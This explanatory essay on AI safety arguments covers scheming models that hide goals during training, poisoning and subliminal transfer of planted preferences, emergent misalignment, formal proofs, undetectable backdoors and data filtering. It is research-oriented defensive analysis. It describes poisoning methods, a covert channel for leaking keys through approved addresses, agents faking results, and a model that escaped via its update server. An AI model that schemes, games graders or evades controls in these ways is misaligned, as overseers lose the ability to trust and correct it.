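A concealed goal is even harder to train away. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is in training will match an aligned model in every situation it recognises as training, even when their goals conflict. A larger and more varied training set can correct more misgeneralised goals, but it puts no pressure on a goal that the model conceals throughout training.

### The counting dispute

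In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines whether training is likely to produce schemers, models that score well in training in order to gain power later. Three of the arguments he considers directly concern inductive bias.

According to the counting argument, a wide range of goals would give a model a reason to scheme. Proving theorems, getting more computers and keeping its present values would all be easier with more power, so a model with any of these goals has a reason to score well until it can gain that power. Far fewer goals would lead a model to do its tasks well for their own sake, so most models that score well would be schemers. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers comes down to some version of this argument.

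Training also seems to favour simple solutions, which is the basis of the simplicity argument. A schemer can have almost any ambitious goal, including a very simple one, whereas an aligned model's goal has to match what its developers intended. Carlsmith finds this argument less persuasive, partly because he thinks the gain in simplicity is quite small.

The speed argument, by contrast, counts against schemers if training favours networks that don't waste computation. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its plans, and perhaps also watch for chances to act on them, while an aligned model can go straight to the task. Developers might be able to strengthen this effect on purpose. It is unclear how much extra computation scheming would need. A schemer might need only an occasional check, which would take little computation compared with a hard task.

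In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that a count of possible goals is no evidence of which goal training finds, unless training picks goals more or less at random. The same style of argument would show that neural networks can't generalise at all. For example, a yes-or-no question about 20 switches has an answer for each of their $2^{20}$ settings, or about a million. If the training data give the answers for 10,000 settings, then $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ different functions fit the data, and nearly all of them do about as well as coin tosses on the remaining settings. Yet when the answers follow a simple pattern, networks trained on such data often predict the rest correctly.

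The post *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general form of such arguments, which includes a condition: the more numerous outcome is likelier only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer one. The disagreement is over whether inductive bias supplies such a reason. It can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})} = \frac{N_s}{N_a} \times \frac{w_s}{w_a}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of scheming and aligned solutions that score well, and $w_s$ and $w_a$ are the average probabilities that training finds a given solution of each kind. The counting argument concerns only the first fraction.

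Suppose there are a million scheming solutions for every aligned one. If training found all solutions with equal probability, it would be a million times as likely to find a scheming solution as an aligned one. But suppose each extra bit of information needed to describe a solution halves the probability that training finds it. If scheming solutions take 10 more bits than aligned ones, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. With 20 more bits the odds are about even, and with 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 against. Singling out one goal among a million takes about 20 bits, so a bias of this kind could cancel the whole advantage in numbers.

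The dispute therefore depends on $w_s/w_a$ for real networks and real training methods, which nobody has measured. The comparison with overfitting shows that inductive bias can outweigh an enormous count, but not that it does so for scheming. Training favours networks that continue a pattern of behaviour, and both schemers and aligned models continue it because they behave alike on ordinary tasks. Researchers also arrived at today's training methods partly by testing networks on held-out data and dropping the methods that did badly, but they have no comparable test for scheming.

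Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, which doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. In this version, there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, so anyone who doesn't know how training will turn out should take the possibility seriously. This is a reasonable basis for caution, but not an estimate of the ratio. Carlsmith considers experiments the most promising source of evidence.

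### Traits that pass through innocuous data

For a harmless trait, researchers can measure how much depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a "student", initially a copy of the original model, on 25,800 of the remaining sequences. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal.

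When the researchers let training change all the student's weights, the student answered "cat" 3% of the time. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change each part of the network. At rank 1, the tightest limit, the student answered "cat" 87% of the time. The data and the original model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training method.

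Feng and colleagues found that tighter limits made unrelated behaviour change more, not less. This held for several kinds of limit, including penalties on large changes to the weights. They suspect that the limits favour simpler solutions, and that the simpler ways to match the teacher's numbers express more of the teacher's preference. This is direct evidence that inductive bias can determine a model's disposition, but it concerns a fondness for cats and doesn't establish the ratio for scheming.

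Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and absent when training could change every weight. It was also sensitive to the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when its instructions began with the same standard line as in training, but only 12.9% without that line. The rate before training was 8.9%.

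Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about middling ranks. When they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA. Even if the effect depended on LoRA, it would still be a concern, because LoRA is a standard way to adapt a model. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish which method its training service uses, so customers can't check. Those customers would have to argue from a training process they can't fully describe.

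The effect also appears when the training data is ordinary text rather than numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to write short answers to everyday requests while feeling warmly about a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 telltale patterns or in which another model detected any sign of the preference. One remaining answer explains an API as "A software intermediary." Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including students from a different model family. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 showed a liking for Reagan in 74% of tests, compared with 0% after training on clean answers.

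None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data reliably stopped this. In one, a model that knew exactly how the attack worked filtered the answers, and in another, a model rewrote every answer.

The data do contain traces of the preference, however. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the average meaning of suspect answers with that of clean ones and looked for the topic that best matched the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had produced the answers and 0.46 when they didn't. So someone screening training data for a planted loyalty can detect a slant across the whole data set even when each answer passes a check on its own. The method needs clean answers for comparison, though, and finding the topic of a slant doesn't remove it.

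### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Even when developers know what is in the data, they may misjudge what a model will learn from it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind.

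They also asked it eight open-ended questions, most of which had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

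Similar training on secure code did not have this result, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that models learn from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content. Someone who checked only the code would have found the two sets of insecure examples equally harmful, although only one made the model broadly misaligned.

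This effect, known as emergent misalignment, surprised even specialists. Researchers have since found internal features that partly explain it. The training strengthens one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Researchers can also better predict when the effect will appear. For example, misaligned answers are more common when a question has the same format as the training data. But a remedy for one unexpected effect may make another worse. Penalties that keep a model close to its original version can confine emergent misalignment to the task it came from, but related penalties strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

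Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not driven by a goal, so it is not evidence that training produces schemers. Most of the training sets in this research are at least partly artificial, and answers to a few questions may not predict harm in practice. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against assuming that a narrow flaw in the data causes only a narrow flaw in the model.

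### How little poisoned data is enough

A data argument also has to account for people who add harmful material on purpose. Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison because even a small percentage of their data is a huge amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest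 models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, the 260 billion tokens of training text was about 155 million documents, and about one in 620,000 was poisoned. A developer who read 10,000 of them at random would then have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

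An automatic filter would probably have caught these documents, since gibberish is easy to recognise. But an attacker could plant something less conspicuous. Souly and colleagues also got similar results with triggers that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether such behaviours survive the safety training that developers normally add later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching effect.

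When Draganov and colleagues planted preferences, success depended on the percentage of answers that were poisoned rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A developer can't rely on one threshold, whether a number of documents or a percentage, below which bad data is harmless.

### Which of the seven cases the training process can predict

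Training-process arguments are most useful when the cause of a failure is visible in the reward. If a grader reads only some of a coding agent's files, the agent isn't penalised for faking results in the others, so developers can expect penalty-avoiding reward seeking and change the grading before training begins. Tests and activations can reveal the problem only once there is a model to examine.

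A wrong specification can be just as visible, but only to someone who asks whether the rule matches what people want. An incentive argument gives false reassurance to anyone who takes the rule for granted. Stronger evidence that training worked is then stronger evidence that the agent will close tickets without solving the customers' problems. Buhl and colleagues likewise argue that exploration is much less useful if the reward is bad.

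These arguments can also warn of a misgeneralised goal. Developers can list goals that would fit the training data as well as the intended one, then add situations where these goals would lead to different behaviour, such as one where the user is a fraudster. This only works for alternatives that someone thinks of, and few people before 2025 would have listed "be malicious in general" as an alternative to "write insecure code".

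Developers can't say how likely a concealed goal is, because the ratio in the counting dispute is unknown. An incentive argument like the debate sketch might still limit the damage, as long as the model hasn't held back during training.

Planted behaviour is the hardest case to predict, because the person who planted it wants the data to look ordinary. Someone with a complete record of the training, including every poisoned document, might still find no sign of what those documents do to the model. Knowing where the data came from would help more than reading samples of it.

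Arguments from the training process don't cover changes that happen after training, unless training continues during use. For example, notes in an agent's memory can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Continued training would give developers a chance to correct such changes, but it could also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage its work.

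Unexpected capabilities are also hard to predict from the training process. Developers can filter dangerous subjects out of the data, but they can't tell from a list of the remaining subjects what a model can work out by combining them. The model that reached the internet through its update server needed only ordinary knowledge of how servers work, not training on how to escape.

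## Which failures would formal proofs miss?

Even when developers can't predict what a model will work out for itself, they can try to prove that certain things never happen. A formal proof requires a specification, a precise statement of what must hold, such as "this program never opens a connection to an address outside the list". It also requires a mathematical description of the system and any parts of its surroundings that the specification mentions. The proof derives the specification from this description in small logical steps, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

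Finding a formal proof can take experts years, but checking one is easy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. People then don't have to trust whoever found the proof, even if it was an AI system. They still have to trust the specification and the description of the system, and be sure that the system they run is the one described.

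### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to supply proofs, or sound upper limits on the probability of harm, before they use a system. In their scheme, a world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is correct.

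"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can read to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. The highest level for specifications would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible cases it has not yet covered.

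The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In 2024 ARIA aimed to have AI manage things like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to use powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed those plans, cancelling £18 million of machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on proof tools and cybersecurity. According to the current call for proposals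 on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack each system. For now, the programme mostly uses AI to prove that other software is secure, a more modest aim than proving that AI is safe.

### A classifier that keeps its answer

Suppose a car contains a network that classifies traffic signs. Given a photograph $x_0$, the network computes a score $f_j$ for each possible sign $j$ and picks the sign $c$ with the highest score. The developer wants to prove that the answer stays the same if every colour value in the photograph changes by at most $\varepsilon$:

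$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \ne c$$

A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the proof has to cover up to $5^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{2147}$.

Verifiers usually carry ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and output $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that $y$ is at most 2. To prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, the verifier splits the input range at zero. In each half, one of the terms is zero, so $y$ is at most 1.

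Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could in the worst case require $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by computing tighter ranges, but some problems remain out of reach.

If the proof succeeds, no change within the distance will alter the network's answer for this photograph. But a sticker on the sign might change a few dozen pixels by 100 steps each, far outside the distance, and the car might then read a 30 as an 80. And if the network misread the original photograph, it will give the same wrong answer for every altered version within the distance.

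### An agent that contacts only approved addresses

Suppose an AI agent can reach the network only through a gateway, a short program that compares each requested address with an approved list $A$. The specification is that every connection in every possible run goes to an address in $A$.

The proof is by induction. At the start no connections exist, so the specification holds. At each later step the gateway either refuses a request or opens a connection after finding the address in $A$. So if all earlier connections went to approved addresses, all connections still do after the next step. The proof uses no facts about the agent, so it holds for an agent of any size with any goal.

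An agent can still do great harm without violating the specification. It might upload the customer database to an approved code-sharing site, where anyone can download it. The model that reached the internet through its update server would also have complied with the specification if the approved list included that server.

The developer could add a rule that no message may contain confidential data. But if the list has 16 addresses, the agent's choice of address can still convey $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per message. With 64 empty messages, it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key to an accomplice who sees which servers it contacts. A stricter specification would rule this out only if somebody had thought of the trick.

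### When the specification omits what matters

The gateway's specification is easy to write because an address is either on the list or not. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. That rule is hard to specify because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Developers can use a measurable substitute for safety, such as a maximum dose for every drug that a medical chatbot recommends. That rule may exclude most of the dangerous advice they have seen, but a chatbot trained to be as helpful as the rule allows might still recommend two drugs that are safe separately and deadly together. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. More capable systems therefore need more exact specifications.

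The same problem affects even small language tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a test problem in which a network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The problem's designers generated variations of each question, some with a language model's help, and turned every variation into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of a question. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

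### When the world model is wrong

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps will hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. Someone has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from experience, and an estimate based on ordinary operation may be far too low for an agent that looks for situations where the world model fails.

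People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A narrow set may leave out something a real person does, but little of use can be proved for a wide set, because somebody could misuse almost any advice. People also change in response to the system. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and a proof that assumed the old behaviour would no longer apply.

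Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must itself be predicting the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. The second is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply is stronger, because the first shows only that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable.

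### When the running system is not the one proved

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this gap causes trouble. The researchers studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested the programs and found 16 bugs.

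| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols themselves | 0 |

The connecting code is typically only a few hundred lines long. Verdi's worked only if the operating system delivered each client's request in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. After a repeated message, a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

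Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind. Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the result suggests that proofs work very well for what they cover. The researchers also built a toolkit for testing the edges of a proved system, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

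A proof about a neural network may not hold when the network runs, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round them and different software may round differently. When two scores are almost tied, the running network may give a different answer from the one proved. Attackers can also get around a proof by exploiting the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems this way.

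### How large a network verifiers can handle

The largest network in the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest models in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. One set of problems for them was deliberately limited to networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

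Within these limits, the tools do well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. But participants vote on which problems go into the main track, so the percentage doesn't show how a verifier would do on a network chosen for its usefulness.

Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One problem set includes networks trained to give provably stable answers on small pictures. One of these networks classified 84% of test pictures correctly, and for 66% the verifier could prove that the correct answer would not change under colour shifts of up to two steps. For a network of the same design trained for shifts of up to eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

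Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The competition does not yet require a derivation that an independent checker could confirm, so a verdict that a property holds is only as reliable as the verifier that returned it.

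The competition's properties concern ranges of numbers, such as scores, distances and power flows. Even with a verifier fast enough for a frontier language model, researchers would still have to define "doesn't deceive the user" as ranges of numbers too.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The same limit applies to safety checks. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever contacts an unapproved address. To learn whether a program $P$ stops, someone could write a second program that runs $P$ with its network access switched off and contacts an unapproved address once $P$ stops. The checker's result for the second program would reveal whether $P$ stops, so no such checker can exist. Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what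 programs compute.

These theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. They don't prevent proofs about a particular program, especially one written to make the proof easy, like the gateway. A checker can also answer "unknown" in hard cases.

For a single response from a language model, the obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation required. A model that reads at most 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible inputs of full length. This number is finite, so a computer could in principle try them all. Undecidability becomes relevant again for an agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory.

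*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give any model a hidden behaviour that the people who receive it cannot detect by trying inputs. The construction uses digital signatures, so finding a trigger without the secret key would be as hard as forging a signature. For certain simple learning methods based on random features, the trainer can hide the behaviour even from someone who has the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

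Undetectable hidden behaviour also limits formal proofs. Suppose a small change to an input triggers the behaviour. If a fast verifier could prove that clean networks are stable against small changes, it would fail on networks with the hidden behaviour, because they are not stable, and its failures would reveal which networks they are. So if the hidden behaviour is undetectable, no fast verifier can prove this stability, even for clean networks.

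The backdoor construction that stays undetectable under full inspection covers only specific learning methods, which do not include ordinary language models. A developer who controls all of training, including the random numbers, can also prevent this attack. Most planted behaviours may be much easier to find. A gateway proof holds even if the model has an undetectable backdoor.

### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

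Defenders of formal methods can argue that proofs are useful without having one that covers a whole AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues list narrower targets, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. None of these requires a definition of harm. HACMS, a US military research programme, showed that such targets are realistic. Ammann recounts that the programme's verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a piloted helicopter.

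The usual objection to formal proofs is that they take too much expert labour, and the labour has grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this, and the 2026 competition gives some support. The developers of the verifier Vibecheck built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second, solving 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Dalrymple also argues in the ARIA interview that it will be harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because the AI's code has to be correct in every case.

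A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is never out of order. The proof checker will accept the proof, and a system rewarded for accepted proofs has no incentive to point out the problem. A person has to notice that the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

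As proofs become easier to produce, trust in a proved system therefore depends more on its specification. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. If AI systems produced 10,000 proved components a week and a person needed an hour to review each specification, the reviews would take 250 people working full time.

AI can also help review specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. A reviewer would have quickly caught the sorting error if an AI had shown them the empty list. But if the AI might have a concealed goal, people would be relying on it to point out omissions it could exploit. Ammann treats it as an open question how far such help depends on the AI being aligned.

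### Which of the seven cases a proof can cover

Proofs are most useful when a failure can do damage only through an act that can be defined exactly. The gateway proof holds whether the agent has a concealed goal, a planted behaviour or an unknown capability. But it doesn't reveal any of these, and the agent can still do harm through approved addresses. The danger is greatest with a concealed goal, because the agent may search for errors in the specification or the connecting code.

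A stability proof can also rule out planted behaviour in a network if the trigger lies within the proved distance of the inputs examined. But in a language model the trigger is more likely to be a phrase or a topic, and no small distance around ordinary inputs would include every possible phrase or topic.

Developers can reduce penalty-avoiding reward seeking by requiring proofs. A coding agent that must prove its program correct for every input gains nothing by faking results in files that graders skip. It may still gain by weakening the specification, so someone other than the agent should write the specification.

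A misgeneralised goal is harder to rule out with a proof, because developers would have to define the intended goal mathematically. For the assistant that satisfies whoever is typing, they could prove that it shows records only to accounts with permission. That restriction would stop an outsider, but not a fraudster who sits down at an employee's unlocked computer.

A proof about a neural network's weights no longer applies once further training changes them. The gateway proof still holds when the agent is retrained or gains new memories, but it no longer protects anyone if an engineer gives the agent a second route to the network.

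Proofs are least suited to catching a wrong specification. The company that rewarded closed tickets could prove that its agent closes every ticket within a day. Its managers might then stop reading complaints from the customers whose problems were never solved.

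## Which failures would designs that limit capability miss?

The company could keep its ticket agent from doing wider damage by giving it access only to the ticket system, but this would not correct the agent's goal. All designs that limit capability work this way. They give developers a reason to think that bad goals could do less harm, but no evidence that a system's goals are good.

Developers can remove a dangerous subject from the training data and then claim that the model doesn't know about it. They can build a system that answers questions but never acts, and claim that it isn't working towards any outcome. They can withhold tools and network access, and claim that the system can't reach certain things even if it knows how to misuse them.

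An inability argument is more general. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it as an argument that AI systems are "not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting". An argument that relies on safeguards around the system, such as isolation, is a control argument. To argue inability, developers name a harmful act, identify the skills it requires, test the system for them as thoroughly as they can, and show that it falls well short. The conclusion therefore rests partly on behavioural evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a template for inability arguments, which it describes as a proof of concept. A full safety case might also have to show, for example, that staff have the right training.

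### Removing knowledge from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model's ignorance holds up. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about areas of biology that someone could misuse. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which was 8% to 9% of all documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that the strict filter would have discarded. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

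The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where guessing would score 25%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version that didn't display the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

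Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on texts about the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what was withstood by models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training.

But a model doesn't need to remember a fact that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied with each one the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented models from using the summaries in this way. No defence they tested withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

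O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text could also read it without the model's help. This is a good reply when the answer is in one paper, but a weaker one when an agent can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds faster than a person could.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine,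 declined slightly.

Whole documents are a crude unit for filtering because models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Such passages are hard to find among hundreds of millions of documents, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at that scale the critical challenge for the method.

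It is less clear how hard filtering is to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict protein sequences, after removing viral proteins from their training data. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The paper estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had expected obtaining data to be the real obstacle, since the data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

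Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that the missing knowledge explains the resistance at all. They got the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* to relearn at almost the same rate as the unfiltered one. After 293 training updates, the filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered model answered 68.9%. These runs were much shorter than the original 10,000 steps, and Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to them, but the result is a serious challenge to treating slow relearning as a guarantee.

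Stronger methods may help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts and trained the model to do badly on them throughout its initial training. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone.

Most of this dispute concerns models whose weights anyone can download. If a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't retrain the model, but they can still paste a document into a prompt. Filtering may work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can't reliably remove tendencies, such as writing toxic text, because a model doesn't need precise facts to have them. If so, filtering can't reliably remove an unwanted goal either.

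### A predictor that has no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world but not try to change it. Its main component is a predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given the evidence.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, developers would rewrite most of the training text as reports of what people have said. "I must not be switched off" would become a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, so the predictor would learn to explain the wish rather than imitate it. Second, developers would train the predictor without regard to the effects of its answers, so training couldn't reinforce answers for steering people.

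The predictor could also check the actions of other systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the consequences first. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a rule for such checks. Let $Q(H \mid a)$ be the predicted probability of harm if action $a$ goes ahead, and $Q(H \mid 0)$ the probability if the system does nothing. The system blocks the action if

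$$\log\frac{Q(H \mid a)}{1-Q(H \mid a)} - \log\frac{Q(H \mid 0)}{1-Q(H \mid 0)} > \alpha$$

If the threshold is $\alpha = 1$ and doing nothing carries a 1% chance of harm, the system would allow an action that raised the chance to 2% (a log-odds difference of 0.70) but block one that raised it to 3% (a difference of 1.12).

The rule fails if the predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that makes dangerous underestimates. To cause a disaster, the underestimates would have to be coordinated across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and training doesn't reward it.

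Like the argument about schemers, this is a counting argument, but here the dangerous solutions are the rare ones. The same objection applies, because inductive bias can favour rare solutions over common ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that training that ignores consequences does not directly select for the dangerous solutions. They have not yet shown this in a working system of the kind they describe, and they give requirements but no finished method for rewriting the training text.

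Even a predictor without goals can become part of something that has them. Suppose a sales program drafts 1,000 emails, asks the predictor how likely each one is to make a customer renew a contract, and sends the email with the highest probability:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(\text{customer renews} \mid a)$$

The predictor only answers questions, but the program and the predictor together pursue an outcome, and the email most likely to achieve it may be misleading. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from building an agent around the predictor. They want every such agent to include the harm check, but their argument doesn't cover agents built without it.

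### Twenty closed routes

Isolation depends on closing every route by which a system could reach the outside world. Suppose engineers list 20 routes and close each with 98% reliability. If the closures fail independently, the chance that at least one route is open is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

To bring this down to 1%, the engineers would have to close each route with about 99.95% reliability.

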